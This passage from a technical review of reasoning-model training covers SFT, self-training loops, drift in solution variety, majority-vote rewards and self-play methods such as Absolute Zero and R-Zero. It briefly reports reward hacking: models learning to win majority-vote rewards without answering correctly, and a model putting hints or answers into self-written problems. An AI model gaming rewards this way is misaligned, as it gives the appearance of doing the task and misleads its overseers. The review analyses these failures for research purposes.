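The difference in coverage was larger on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which they tested without RL. Ordinary SFT raised pass@1 from 21.0% to 23.5% but cut pass@16 from 64.1% to 55.5%. PriFT-mass raised pass@1 to 40.7% and pass@16 to 69.6%. Calculating the frozen model's probabilities takes one extra pass over the data, which adds about a third to the compute needed for a single epoch of SFT.

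The frozen model has to come from before SFT. In a test with medical questions, Wang and colleagues found that finetuning the frozen model on as few as 2,000 examples made its weights much less useful. Like weight averaging, PriFT depends on information in the earlier model that the finetuned one is losing.

### Choosing more varied solutions

Changing the training data can also preserve diversity, without any earlier checkpoint. Zhang and colleagues tested whether SFT on more varied solutions leads to better coverage after RL. They selected two equal-sized sets from a pool of verified solutions, one varied and one deliberately uniform. They trained a model on each set, then applied the same RL to both models.

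To compare solutions, they split each one into steps and used fixed rules to label each step by type, such as computation, checking or backtracking. They then described each solution with a list of numbers, which they call a fingerprint, based on how often each type occurs, which types follow one another and how the reasoning branches. For the varied set, they grouped solutions with similar fingerprints into clusters and repeatedly picked the solution farthest from those already chosen in its cluster. For the uniform set, they took the solutions closest to the average fingerprint.

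The main experiment used RLVE, a collection of puzzle generators with automatic checkers. A 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model was trained with SFT on 50,000 solutions to puzzles from 64 generators, then with GRPO on puzzles from 384. After GRPO, the model trained on varied solutions scored 16.9 points higher in pass@8 on the 321 generators that SFT had not covered. It also scored higher on the generators that SFT had covered and at every difficulty level, including levels harder than any in training.

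With eight attempts per puzzle, the model trained on varied solutions solved all but 53 of the test puzzles that the other model solved, plus 1,133 that the other model missed. The reported overlap of 95.67% implies that the two models solved roughly 2,300 and 1,220 puzzles respectively.

RL did not close this gap, even though it trained both models on the generators missing from SFT. We would expect this if SFT determines which correct answers RL can find. The two models that Zhang and colleagues tested on mathematics before RL, described earlier, support this explanation only weakly. The varied version gave both right and wrong answers on 54.7% of the problems and the uniform version on 46.9%, but the model before SFT was already at 51.6%, just two problems behind the varied version. The two RLVE models showed the same pattern on puzzles. After varied SFT, more groups mixed right and wrong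 answers and fewer were all wrong.

The 16.9-point gap is larger than what a developer would gain in practice, because few developers would deliberately choose the most uniform solutions. Zhang and colleagues also compared their method with random selection and four other ways of choosing solutions, using three public collections of reasoning data. After RL, their method scored higher in every comparison, by 1.2% to 10.8% in relative terms.

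The two RLVE sets may differ in more than variety of method. The researchers selected from the solutions to puzzles from all 64 generators together, and different puzzles call for different kinds of steps, so the uniform set may have covered fewer kinds of puzzle as well as fewer ways of solving each one. The fingerprints also partly reflect wording. In a similar pair of sets for Qwen3-4B, solutions to the same problem were 2.3 times as far apart in the varied set but used about the same number of reasoning patterns.

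Selecting for variety can help even when one model writes all the solutions. When Qwen3-4B-Thinking wrote them, it raised average pass@8 after RL by 3.4 to 6.2 points over ten mathematics benchmarks. RL lasted only 30 or 50 steps in those runs, so longer training could narrow the difference. Using more models did seem to help in other experiments. Qwen3-4B-Base gained about 18 points of pass@64 on a set of logic puzzles when twelve models wrote the solutions instead of one, with the number of solutions held fixed. Some of that gain may come from the quality of the eleven added models rather than from variety.

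Each RLVE comparison between varied and uniform solutions used one training run per condition. After RL, correct answers from the Qwen3 models trained on varied solutions differed about 15–17% more in their word pairs than those from the models trained on uniform solutions. This is evidence of more varied wording, but not necessarily of more varied methods. The coverage results are much stronger evidence because a split of 1,133 puzzles to 53 is too lopsided to come from sampling noise, though a second training run could change the size of the gap.

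## Training on the model's own checked solutions

Self-training doesn't need an earlier checkpoint or a stronger model to write examples. With an exact check, the model can keep its coverage even as its correct solutions become more alike. If the model judges its own answers instead, it can lose coverage too.

### The loop, and how it differs from RL

A typical loop has five steps.

1. Take a set of problems and a model, either a base model or one that has already gone through SFT.
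2. Sample a number of answers to each problem, for example 50.
3. Check every answer and discard those that fail.
4. Finetune the model on the remaining answers by SFT.
5. Return to step 2 with the new model.

The first gradient step of the finetuning is, on average, in the same direction as a REINFORCE update, but can differ in size. Both raise the log-probability of right answers and ignore wrong ones. REINFORCE then draws new answers from the updated model, while self-training continues on the old ones, often for many steps. *Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) lists 2,000 gradient steps in batches of 64 in its finetuning settings. Over that many steps, the model can become overconfident in its own answers, as it can with examples from any other source.

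GRPO also learns from wrong answers, which self-training discards. In the earlier algebra example, lowering the wrong answer's score until its probability vanishes would raise algebra from 0.80 to 0.89 and each of the other two methods from 0.05 to 0.056, even if no sample had used those two methods. Self-training can make the wrong answer less likely only by raising the probability of the answers it keeps. If those all use algebra, geometry loses probability along with the wrong answer.

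Problems that the model already solves can also dominate the training set. With 50 samples per problem, Model A from the earlier example would produce about 15 right answers to each of its ten problems. Model B would produce about 285 right answers across its six easy problems and, on average, 0.2 across its four hard ones. Almost all of Model B's training data would repeat what it can already do, so further SFT would mostly make it more confident. Capping the number of answers per problem would balance the data better, but it could not supply the missing solutions to the hard problems.

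### How variety drifts away

Even a perfect check does not stop the loop from losing methods by chance. Let q_i be the share of a model's correct solutions to one problem that use method i, and let

V = 1 − Σ q_i².

This is the probability that two correct solutions, picked at random, use different methods. Suppose that the loop keeps N correct solutions and that finetuning makes the model reproduce their proportions exactly. Two solutions from the new model then copy the same kept solution with probability 1/N, in which case they share a method. Otherwise they copy two different kept solutions, which the old model drew independently, and these use different methods with probability V. Therefore

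E[V_new] = (1 − 1/N) V.

With four equally likely methods, V starts at 0.75. If N is 4, its expected value falls to 0.56 after one round, then to 0.42, 0.32, 0.24 and 0.18 over the next four. Nothing in the loop favors any method, so each method's expected share stays at 25%. But a method can be missing from the kept solutions by chance, and then it can never return under these assumptions. Population geneticists use the same equation for genetic drift, in which a gene variant dies out by chance in a small population.

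The loss depends heavily on how many solutions the loop keeps and how closely the new model fits them. The table gives the expected V for several versions of the loop, starting from 0.75.

| Version of the loop | After 5 rounds | After 20 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| N = 4, exact fit | 0.18 | 0.002 |
| N = 16, exact fit | 0.54 | 0.21 |
| N = 50, exact fit | 0.68 | 0.50 |
| N = 4, halfway between the previous model and the kept solutions | 0.54 | 0.21 |
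| N = 4, halfway between the base model and the kept solutions | 0.69 | 0.69 |

In the last two rows, the new model's proportions are the average of the kept solutions' proportions and those of an earlier model. Averaging with the previous model only slows the loss of diversity, while averaging with the base model stops it almost immediately because the base model's methods return in every round. A loop that restarts finetuning from the base model each time, and stops before fitting the data perfectly, should behave somewhat like the last row.

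**Temperature** systematically shifts the balance between methods, toward the more common one below 1 and toward an even split above 1. For a single choice between methods, each round of sampling at temperature T and fitting the samples exactly raises the ratio of two methods' probabilities to the power 1/T. At T = 0.75, a 60–40 split becomes about 85–15 after five rounds, even with unlimited samples. At T = 1.25, it becomes about 53–47. High temperatures also cause more mistakes, but an exact check removes those before they reach the training set, so a self-training loop can use a higher temperature than a model that has to answer correctly on its first attempt.

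*B-STaR* (2024) adjusts the loop's temperature in this way. Each round, it balances exploration (finding new good answers) with exploitation (using the reward to pick them out) by choosing the sampling temperature and the reward threshold for keeping an answer. It needs only 600 problems from the MATH dataset to choose these settings. In preliminary trials, drawing more samples per problem also tended to help, which is consistent with the drift formula if the loop keeps more solutions as a result.

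**Choosing rare solutions** can offset the drift directly. If the four methods are equally likely and the loop draws 50 correct solutions, all four will almost certainly appear. Keeping one of each would leave V at 0.75, even though N is only 4. *DIVE* (2025) combines a larger pool of samples with a selection step. Its outputs were more diverse than an ordinary loop's on six measures in every round, and the difference grew over time, as we would expect if the ordinary loop's losses compound.

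The drift formula also unrealistically treats each problem separately. Song, Kempe and Munos found evidence of transfer between problems during RL. At first, the model trained with RL had solved more of the training problems at least once than the starting model did with the same number of samples, but it eventually fell behind. It also gave fewer different answers to problems it had not yet solved, even though those problems had never earned a reward. Similar transfer seems likely in self-training, where problems for which the model found no right answer add nothing to the training set but share the model's parameters with those that do.

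### When the model judges its own answers

Song, Zhang and colleagues studied training loops without an outside check, using Qwen-1.5 base models with 7, 14, 32 and 72 billion parameters on GSM8K. Each model wrote a short justification before judging each of its own answers correct or incorrect, and was then trained on the answers it had approved.

To measure how useful this judgement was, the researchers subtracted the accuracy of all of a model's answers from the accuracy of those it approved. This difference, which they call the generation-verification gap, was 1.8 to 4.1 percentage points for the four models before self-training. It fell to nearly zero within two or three rounds, at a similar rate for every model size. This is plausible because, once a model has learned to avoid the mistakes it can recognise, most of its remaining mistakes are ones it would approve.

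After the first round, the 7B and 14B models gained more accuracy than their judgements could account for. Song, Zhang and colleagues attribute the extra gain to the models learning the required answer format, which has little to do with better reasoning.

The researchers tracked the 7B model's pass@k over successive rounds and found that it rose at small k but fell at large k. On the harder MATH problems, the loop took about four rounds to level off, and pass@k again fell at large k. The researchers suggest that the model failed to identify rare correct answers and so converged on wrong ones.

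A simplified example shows how this can happen even if the judge is helpful on average. Suppose a model answers each of two problems correctly 10% of the time and makes the same mistake the other 90% of the time. On the first problem, it approves 90% of its right answers and 45% of its mistakes, so each round doubles the odds of a right answer. On the second, it approves 60% of its right answers and 90% of its mistakes, so each round cuts the odds by a third.

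| | Right on problem 1 | Right on problem 2 | Average pass@1 | Average pass@32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before self-training | 10% | 10% | 10% | 97% |
| After three rounds | 47% | 3% | 25% | 82% |

With an exact check, the loop would discard the mistake on both problems, so the right answer could not lose probability to it.

Song, Zhang and colleagues tested this explanation by changing the judge while still training the 7B model. When they used ground-truth labels, pass@k no longer fell. When they used the 72B model as the judge, pass@k fell as before, because the larger model also approved wrong answers on some problems.

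This comparison is the best evidence here that self-training does not have to reduce coverage. However, it tested only one model on grade-school problems, and its standard set-up of 128 answers per problem could not reliably detect a loss that appears only at several hundred. Many of the losses that Yue and colleagues found in RL, which also uses an exact check, appeared at tens or hundreds of samples.

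### Narrower solutions despite an exact check

Correct solutions can become more alike even when coverage doesn't fall. Wu, Li and Liu (2024), in *Progress or Regress?*, first finetuned LLaMA-2-7B, Mistral-7B and LLaMA-3-8B on the solutions in a dataset. In each later round, they sampled 50 answers per problem from each model at a temperature of 0.75, checked them against known solutions, and continued training the latest version of the model.

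They compared three kinds of loop. The first used SFT on correct answers. The second used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on correct answers paired with incorrect ones as negative examples. The third alternated between the two. The table gives percentage accuracy on GSM8K after the initial SFT and in each loop's best round.

| Model | After initial SFT | SFT loop | DPO loop | Alternating loop |
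|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B | 41.6 | 53.9 | 48.5 | 52.9 |
| Mistral-7B | 61.8 | 68.9 | 71.0 | 72.8 |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 66.4 | 69.1 | 71.0 | 73.3 |

Across the four datasets they used, accuracy generally rose over the first few rounds, then levelled off or declined slightly after four or five.

In Mistral-7B, diversity fell over successive rounds among both correct and incorrect answers, whichever loop was used. This was true of all three measures: the number of distinct short word sequences, the average distance between text embeddings, and, for mathematics, the share of distinct equations. The DPO loop kept slightly more diversity by the embedding measure, so negative examples may help a little, but they did not prevent the narrowing.

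The decline also occurred among correct answers, so the removal of mistakes does not fully explain it. Part of the decline may still be an artefact of set size. As a model becomes more accurate, more of its 50 answers are correct, and the share of distinct equations tends to fall as the set of correct answers grows, even if the model's methods stay the same. The average distance between embeddings avoids this set-size effect, but it partly reflects wording. None of these measures meets the requirements of the variety test.

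Wu, Li and Liu also tested whether later rounds had taught the model to solve new problems. They took the test problems that a later model answered correctly on a single greedy attempt but the model after the initial SFT had missed, and drew up to 64 samples from the earlier model on those problems. Its pass@k approached 100%, so it could already solve nearly all of them. They conclude that self-training mainly makes the model better at selecting answers it could already produce.

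That conclusion fits sharpening, but the test probably favored it. A model can miss a problem on its greedy attempt and still solve it in a large share of its samples, and such problems are the easiest for a later round to gain. Wu, Li and Liu found little new coverage, but they did not measure the later model's pass@k on problems the earlier one could solve, so their results do not show how much old coverage the model lost.

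They did find losses on less familiar problems. After training on GSM8K, the SFT and alternating loops lowered accuracy on algebra problems from MATH. The DPO loop raised overall accuracy there but widened the gap between the easiest and hardest problems. Yuan, Zhang and colleagues similarly report in *Superficial Self-Improved Reasoners Benefit from Model Merging* that self-training improves accuracy on familiar reasoning tasks but reduces it on others. Their remedy, model merging, is related to the weight averaging described in the previous section.

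### Rewarding agreement or confidence

For problems without known solutions, training can use a majority vote among the model's samples and reward the answers that match the most common one. This works as long as the most common answer is usually right, but it also rewards the model for giving the same answer across samples.

Suppose a model gives the right answer with probability 0.5 on six of ten problems, where it is the most common answer. On the other four, it gives the right answer with probability 0.2 and one particular wrong answer with probability 0.5. If training continues until the model always gives the answer that was initially most likely, pass@1 rises from 0.38 to 0.60, but pass@16 falls from 0.99 to 0.60. The trained model gives in one sample the answer that a vote over many samples would have chosen before training, so further samples no longer help.

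In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025), RL with majority-vote rewards at first improved the model's reasoning and the quality of its feedback for the next round. With prolonged training, however, performance suddenly and completely collapsed. The models had learned to maximise the voting reward without answering correctly, a form of reward hacking. For instance, a model that gave the same answer to every problem would always win the vote and earn full reward.

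Rewarding confidence has a related effect. According to Song, Zhang and colleagues, *Self-Improvement in Language Models: The Sharpening Mechanism* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2024) develops a theory of self-training that scores a full answer by the probability the model assigns to it. The paper proves that SFT on selected samples is an optimal way to do this under certain conditions on coverage.

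Such a loop can narrow a model quickly. Suppose it draws four samples and keeps only the most probable one. If two answers have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, the less likely one is kept only when all four samples contain it, which happens 2.6% of the time. If the model is then trained to match the kept samples exactly, the 60–40 split becomes roughly 97–3 after one round. This is useful if the more probable answer is usually right, but it removes the alternatives much faster than chance would. It would also remove one of two equally correct methods if the model gave the other a higher probability.

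An outside check does not guarantee stable training either. *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress* describes training Qwen-2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters on competitive programming problems, using REINFORCE for ten successive periods of 20 steps each. A grader gave each program a reward of 1 or 0. Pass@1 peaked within tens of steps and then fell, sometimes almost to zero. The paper attributes this to over-optimisation on the training task. This collapse is a more general failure than a loss of diversity.

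### Training on samples without a check

A model can also train on all its samples without checking them, which is a form of self-distillation. An exact fit to unlimited samples drawn at temperature 1 would reproduce the original model. With fewer samples, the model would drift, and its wrong answers could gain probability as easily as its right ones. Any systematic improvement therefore has to come from how the model draws its samples.

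The right sampling settings could improve both accuracy and variety. Suppose a solution contains 50 positions where only one token is acceptable. At each one, the model gives that token a probability of 0.99 and spreads the rest over many bad tokens, so it gets all 50 right only 61% of the time. At one other position, the model chooses between two methods, with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2.

If the loop excludes very unlikely tokens and samples at a temperature of 1.5, the slips disappear, and the probabilities of choosing the common and rarer methods become about 0.72 and 0.28. A model that fits these samples exactly will make fewer mistakes and use the rarer method more often. On a problem that only the rarer method can solve, pass@1 would rise from 0.12 to 0.28, and pass@5 would rise more, from 0.48 to 0.81. These gains don't require checking which method works.

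In this example, however, the original model would do equally well with the same sampling settings, because training only builds them into the weights. A fair test of unfiltered self-distillation would therefore compare the new model with the original, using the original's best temperature and cutoff for each k. If the new model still had a higher pass@k, some of the improvement must come from transfer between problems or from other effects of finetuning.

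Even with tuned sampling settings, Dang and colleagues' finetuned models fell far short of the best possible choice of answers, which suggests that such settings can add only so much after SFT. If an answer is still missing from the samples after tuning, training the model to fit those samples exactly cannot restore it.

### The self-improvement half of the original claim

Dang and colleagues cite *Mind the Gap* and Huang and colleagues' sharpening theory for the claim that self-training also causes diversity collapse. The abstract in which Dang and colleagues made their claim about self-improvement describes no self-improvement experiment, and their longer paper contains RL runs but no separate self-training run.

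*Mind the Gap* is weak evidence about whether self-training can restore coverage lost to SFT. Song, Zhang and colleagues used base models to avoid the effects of earlier finetuning, so their models had no such loss to reverse. Their results show that a self-training loop can reduce coverage when its judge makes mistakes. The same model's coverage did not fall with ground-truth labels, which are the closest match to the checks in RLVR.

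Wu, Li and Liu's experiment fits the claim more closely because their loops began after SFT. Variety among Mistral-7B's correct solutions fell further during self-training. But they did not measure pass@k across rounds, and the initial SFT may not have lowered coverage. Neither experiment tests whether self-training can restore pass@k in a model known to have lost it.

A direct test would start from an over-trained checkpoint, run several rounds of sampling and finetuning on solutions that pass an exact check, and compare the resulting pass@k with that of an early SFT checkpoint. If the model solves a problem once in a thousand attempts, 50 samples have about a 5% chance of including a right answer, and five rounds of 50 have about a 22% chance if nothing else changes. Once a right answer appears, finetuning can make it common, so some coverage could return. Problems that the model already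 solves almost every time would add little, so the test would need others, such as new problems of suitable difficulty.

Variety is less likely to recover. If solutions are sampled at a temperature of 1 and rare ones get no preference, training the model to fit its own correct answers exactly cannot raise the expected V on any problem. To raise it, a training loop would need to transfer uncommon methods from other problems or favor uncommon methods that the model still samples.

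## New problems, outside data and the limits of bootstrapping

If a missing solution does not appear in a model's own samples, the training loop needs some other input to recover it. That input could be the original data, new problems, another model's solutions, or a checker that can distinguish right answers from wrong ones when the model cannot.

### Keeping the original data

Training on generated text alone loses rare cases first. Suppose 1% of the solutions in a dataset use geometry, and a model learns this proportion exactly. If it then writes 100 solutions, there is a 37% chance that none of them uses geometry, in which case a new model that fits those solutions will never use it either. A thousand solutions would almost certainly include geometry, but there would be the same 37% chance of missing a method with a share of 0.1%. *AI Models Collapse When Trained on Recursively Generated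 Data* (Shumailov et al., 2024) describes the result of repeating this process, which Karouzos and colleagues summarise as a progressive disappearance of the distribution's tails, or rare cases.

In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) found that errors kept growing when each round's generated data replaced the earlier data, but stayed bounded when they added the new data to the old.

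The drift formula for self-training helps to explain the difference. Let V again be the probability that two solutions to a problem use different methods. Suppose a loop starts with N original solutions and adds N of its own in every round, and the model always fits the whole pool exactly. In round t, the new solutions make up 1/(t + 1) of the pool, and the expected value of V becomes

E[V_new] = (1 − 1/(N(t + 1)²)) V.

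If the new solutions replace the old ones, the factor is 1 − 1/N in every round. The table shows the average share of the original V that remains when N is 4.

| | After 5 rounds | After 20 rounds | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace the old solutions | 24% | 0.3% | 0% |
| Add to the old solutions | 88% | 86% | 85% |

When data accumulates across rounds, the losses shrink so fast that their total is limited, even though the original solutions make up less than 5% of the pool after 20 rounds.

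Accumulation preserves only the variety in the original data. If the SFT examples had one solution per problem, keeping them would preserve the narrowing. Broader data can restore some diversity, as when a second round of SFT recovered a median of 40% of what Olmo 3 Think had lost.

### New versions of old problems

New problems can slow the loss of sampling diversity even when the model writes them itself. In *Beyond Pass@1*, Liang, Li and colleagues (2025) argue that RL on a limited set of problems lets a model earn rewards by repeating memorised solutions. Their method, SvS, has the model rewrite the problems during training.

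1. The model attempts the training problems, and a check compares its answers with the known ones.
2. For problems it seldom solves, the model reads one of its own correct solutions and writes new problems that should have the same answer.
3. The model attempts the new problems, and the check reuses the original answer.
4. GRPO trains the model on both sets of attempts, and also on writing the problems.

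Liang and colleagues first considered rewarding every new problem that the model could solve at least once. They found that the model could easily exploit this by putting hints, or even the answer, into the problem, so they rewarded only problems that the model solved at a moderate rate.

They trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on DAPO-17k, a set of mathematics problems with integer answers, and tested it on six sets of competition problems. The table gives the average scores as percentages, including scores for the variants they ran to find out where the gain came from.

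| Training | Pass@1 | Pass@32 |
|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 11.2 | 35.2 |
| Ordinary RL | 22.5 | 44.6 |
| Ordinary RL for longer | 24.6 | 46.3 |
| Ordinary RL, extra samples on hard problems | 21.7 | 50.9 |
| SvS on easier problems | 22.8 | 42.8 |
| SvS | 27.9 | 53.1 |

SvS beat ordinary RL by 8.5 points at pass@32, but just drawing extra samples on hard problems accounted for 6.3 of those points. Writing new problems made more difference to pass@1. The researchers chose the checkpoints for this comparison by their scores on AIME, which is also part of the average, so the exact gaps are less certain.

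Liang and colleagues also measured pass@k up to 1,024. On AIME, both ordinary RL and SvS scored higher than the starting model at every k. On MATH-500, ordinary RL fell below the starting model at large k, while SvS remained above it. The MATH-500 result is stronger evidence because lucky guesses can add a lot to AIME scores with that many samples.

These gains are relative to the already finetuned Instruct model, which had a higher pass@32 than its base model on most of the tests. The exception was the harder English section of OlymMATH, where the base model scored 15.2% and the Instruct model 9.5%. Ordinary RL raised the Instruct model's score to 18.3%, or to 16.4% when the training problems came from MATH instead. Both results pass the coverage test at k = 32 with the base model as the reference. But pass@1 on that section was below 5% for every model, so the comparison depends on rare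 successes.

SvS is also limited because every new problem inherits its original's answer, so it cannot produce kinds of answers that the original set lacks. After SvS training on DAPO-17k, single-attempt accuracy on MATH-500, where many answers are not integers, fell from 82.6% to 75.6%, while ordinary RL raised it to 87.0%. Adding 8,000 outside problems with other kinds of answers raised the SvS model's accuracy to 88.6%.

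Liang and colleagues describe SvS as self-improvement without external guidance. No other model supplies solutions, but the starting problems and their answers came from people or other outside sources, and every reward depends on those answers.

### Problems written from scratch

*Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) also removed the outside problems. One model proposes programming tasks and solves them, and a Python interpreter provides the answers. For example, the model might write a program that reverses a list and drops the last item, with 3, 1, 4 as the input, which gives 4, 1 when run. The model must then predict the output, find an input that produces it (9, 1, 4 also works), or work out the program from examples.

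The proposing role gets no reward for a task that the model always or never solves. For other tasks, its reward is 1 minus the solve rate, which favors tasks that are hard but possible. The labels come from running the code, so they are correct even when the model could not have worked them out.

Training on these tasks raised the average mathematics score of two 7-billion-parameter Qwen models by 10.9 and 15.2 points, although none of the tasks were mathematics problems. In *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning*, Chae, Alam and Rastogi (2025) tested whether coverage had grown as well by comparing Absolute Zero models of 3 and 7 billion parameters with their base models on programming problems and AIME. The trained models did better than the base models at small k but worse at large k.

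The drop at large k was not statistically significant, which Chae and colleagues take as a sign that self-play preserves coverage better than ordinary RL. The result does not establish this, because the test may have been too small to confirm a real drop and their pass@k curves do not include a model trained with ordinary RL. Token entropy also fell during self-play, though more slowly when they stopped training the proposing role.

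Most mathematics questions have no interpreter to provide the answer, so *R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) uses a majority vote instead. It starts with two copies of a base model, a Challenger that writes questions and a Solver that answers them. The Challenger gets the highest reward when half of the Solver's samples give its most common answer. The Solver then trains with that answer as the label. Huang, Yu and colleagues report that this raised Qwen3-4B-Base's average mathematics score by 6.49 points.

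The gains did not last in a longer test. In *Questioning the Questions*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), two of whom also worked on R-Zero, ran the method on the same model for ten rounds. Its average score on seven mathematics benchmarks rose from 46.2 to 49.1 in round three, then fell to 34.6 by round ten, far below the base model's score.

A growing share of R-Zero's questions were invalid, for instance because a condition was missing or two assumptions contradicted each other. GPT-5.6-Sol, an OpenAI model used as a judge, rated 76.5% of a sample of questions as valid in round one but only 39.5% in round five. R-Zero keeps only the questions on which the Solver's answers partly agree, and this filter made the problem worse. Only 27.6% of the questions that passed it were valid. By these figures, an invalid question was about 1.7 times as likely to pass as a valid one. A filter based on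 agreement can't easily distinguish a question with no right answer from a hard one, since both produce scattered answers.

The second problem was repetition. The five most common types of question rose from 17% of a sample of the training data in round one to 69% in round five. R-Zero penalises repeated wording, but the questions asked for the same thing with different wording and numbers, so the penalty treated a single type as 22 separate groups. *RISE* (2026) reports a similar narrowing in models that handle images, whose self-written questions collapse to a small set of skills without controls on quality and balance.

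Li, Huang and colleagues tested whether invalid questions did harm by training the same model on two versions of a set of 1,273 questions. One version contained 507 invalid questions, and in the other GPT-5.6-Sol had repaired them. The model's final score was 46.5 with the invalid questions and 49.9 with the repaired ones. This is direct evidence that a checker needs to examine the questions as well as the answers, at least when the labels come from a vote.

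The paper's own method, R-Quest, first trains the Solver to recognise invalid questions. It also uses a frozen copy of the base model to reject questions that repeat a type already in the batch. The table compares the two methods at round ten.

| | R-Zero | R-Quest |
|---|---|---|
| Valid questions written | 49.0% | at least 94.5% |
| Correct majority-vote labels on valid questions | 2.1% | 54.7% |
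| Average mathematics score | 34.6 | 51.9 |

R-Quest's best score in the first five rounds was 51.6, and five more rounds added only 0.3 points. Its scores did not collapse, but without the validity check they collapsed late in training, and without the novelty check they declined more gently. These scores measure accuracy, so they do not show what happened to coverage.

R-Quest also depends on outside information. GPT-5.6-Sol labelled the questions used to train the Solver to judge validity and supplied their reference answers, and every round reuses a small share of this data. The Solver did improve at judging validity during the loop, from 64.8% to 72.9% balanced accuracy on separate questions, where accepting every question as valid would score 50%.

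Other projects use different methods to keep the questions varied or accurate. *Preventing Curriculum Collapse in Self-Evolving Reasoning Systems* (2026) divides the space of questions into fixed regions and tracks how often the model writes questions in each. *R-Diverse* (2026) reports a steady rise in average mathematics score from 49.2 to 56.5 over five rounds, although Li, Huang and colleagues measured a smaller gain, from 46.2 to 49.8, when they ran it on Qwen3-4B-Base. *D²Evo* (2026) bases its new questions on existing ones from outside the loop. Majority-vote labels were correct for 33.7% of the questions its base model wrote, and for 64.5% after one round of training the question writer. *Dr. Zero* (2026) trains without prepared questions but gives the model a search tool, so it can get facts from documents.

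### Solutions from a stronger model

A model can also learn from correct solutions that it would almost never write itself. LUFFY, from *Learning to Reason under Off-Policy Guidance* (2025), adds a stronger model's complete solutions to the groups that GRPO learns from. QuestA, another 2025 method, gives the model the first half of such a solution as a hint and lets it finish.

Jiang, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Expert Guidance for Effective and Diverse Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, argue that both methods make the model imitate too much. Their alternative, MENTOR, uses the stronger model only where the model in training is unsure of its next token. At each step, it samples from

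(1 − w) π + w π*,

where π is the model's distribution over the next token, π* is the stronger model's, and w grows with the entropy of π, up to 1.

Suppose a problem has three points where the model must choose the right step, and it does so with probability 0.01 at each. Its chance of getting all three right is one in a million. If the stronger model gives the right step a probability of 0.60 and w is 0.5, the mixture gives it about 0.305, and the chance of getting all three right becomes 2.8%. Eight samples from the mixture would then include at least one with all three steps right about 21% of the time.

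MENTOR trains on both ordinary and mixed samples. It uses a mixed sample only if its reward is above the average of the ordinary samples, so the model does not learn from mixed samples that fail. The weight on mixed samples declines during training.

The table gives average accuracy over nine tests for models trained from three base models.

| Method | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
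| Ordinary RL | 20.6 | 31.0 | 42.8 |
| LUFFY | 21.5 | 31.1 | 42.8 |
| QuestA | 19.0 | 31.8 | 44.1 |
| MENTOR | 23.8 | 35.3 | 46.7 |

LUFFY's model copied words such as "okay" and "wait" from the stronger model far more than was useful. QuestA helped the Qwen models but hurt Llama, and Jiang and colleagues suggest that a weaker model has trouble finishing the problem once the hint ends. On Qwen2.5-7B, they found that ordinary RL left pass@32 at or below the base model's level, while LUFFY and QuestA raised it. They report that MENTOR raised pass@32 by 9.2% on average but don't specify the baseline.

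MENTOR may be less suited to repairing a model after heavy SFT, because such a model can be confident where it has lost alternatives. Suppose it gives algebra a probability of 0.99 and geometry 0.01 at some point, for an entropy of only 0.056. If w reaches 1 at an entropy of 1, w would be 0.056. A stronger model that gave geometry 0.60 would then raise its probability only to about 0.04. Jiang and colleagues started from base models, so their experiments do not test this.

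MENTOR, LUFFY and QuestA use solutions that a stronger model has already learned to find, so their gains come from outside data rather than bootstrapping. Such data can raise coverage, and even add methods that the model never had, but these gains don't show that a model can improve from its own output. The approach is also unavailable to the most capable models because, as Zhao and colleagues point out, they have no stronger model to learn from.

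### Why a loop might run out

RL and self-training mostly raise pass@1 towards the pass@k the model already had, and the model learns little from problems it always or never solves. As training continues on a fixed set of problems, fewer and fewer are ones it solves only some of the time. In Liang and colleagues' experiment with ordinary RL, pass@1 and pass@32 on AIME both levelled off after about 450 steps.

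The number of samples needed for further progress can also rise steeply. Suppose 100 problems have success rates between 10% and 1%, another 100 have rates between 1% and 0.1%, and so on. If solving one problem does not help with any other, a loop that draws 1,000 samples per problem will solve roughly the first 200. Each further hundred takes ten times as many samples as the last. A loop with a limited sampling budget would soon seem to stop improving, even though more samples would still solve more problems. If training also lowers the success rates on unsolved problems, the loop will stop improving even earlier.

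Chae and colleagues make a stronger claim, arguing that self-play cannot give probability to solutions outside the base model's support. This rules out very little unless "support" means effective support, the solutions the model has a realistic chance of sampling. The claim is then an empirical one, that training cannot make very rare solutions common. Qu cites some evidence for it from experiments by Qin and colleagues, in which RL mainly made models more reliable on problems they could already solve, while weak planning created a "coverage wall" on newer ones.

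### Ways past the limit

The argument assumes that training on one problem does not improve performance on others, which is often false. Absolute Zero's gains in mathematics came from training on programming tasks, and models have learned through RL to combine skills that they had previously used only separately. If training on problems with a 1% success rate raises the success rate on other problems from 0.01% to 1%, the model can then learn from those problems too.

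Search can also reach solutions that independent samples would miss. In the earlier four-step example, a model that got each step right 1% of the time solved the problem only about once in 100 million attempts. If each step can be checked, the model can retry it until it succeeds, which takes about 400 attempts in total. Training on the solution could then make the model produce it often without search. AlphaZero, the DeepMind system that Zhao and colleagues take as their model, learned board games by combining self-play with search in a similar way. But many reasoning problems have no reliable way to check a single step, and a tool that checks steps is an outside input.

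Even without search, an exact checker adds information that the model lacked. If the model has a 50% chance of being right, a check gives one bit of information. If the chance is 0.1%, a check gives only about 0.01 bits on average, although the rare success gives about 10. A training loop that uses an exact checker is therefore not closed in the sense that matters for model collapse. A majority vote over the model's own answers adds no such information, and R-Zero's labels show how wrong the vote can be.

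These replies make a universal ceiling unlikely for tasks with an exact checker. But progress may still become too slow to be useful, because transfer may weaken as the remaining problems become less like the solved ones.

### Telling a ceiling from slow progress

Early results can look the same in both cases. Suppose a loop can at first learn only from problems with a success rate of at least 0.1%, and the first round of training multiplies the success rate on harder problems by ten. In one scenario, every later round also multiplies it by ten, while in the other, each round's factor is the square root of the previous one. The table gives the lowest original success rate that the loop can reach in each scenario.

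| Round | Steady transfer | Weakening transfer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 2 | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| 3 | 0.001% | 0.003% |
| 6 | 0.000001% | 0.0012% |
| Limit | none | 0.001% |

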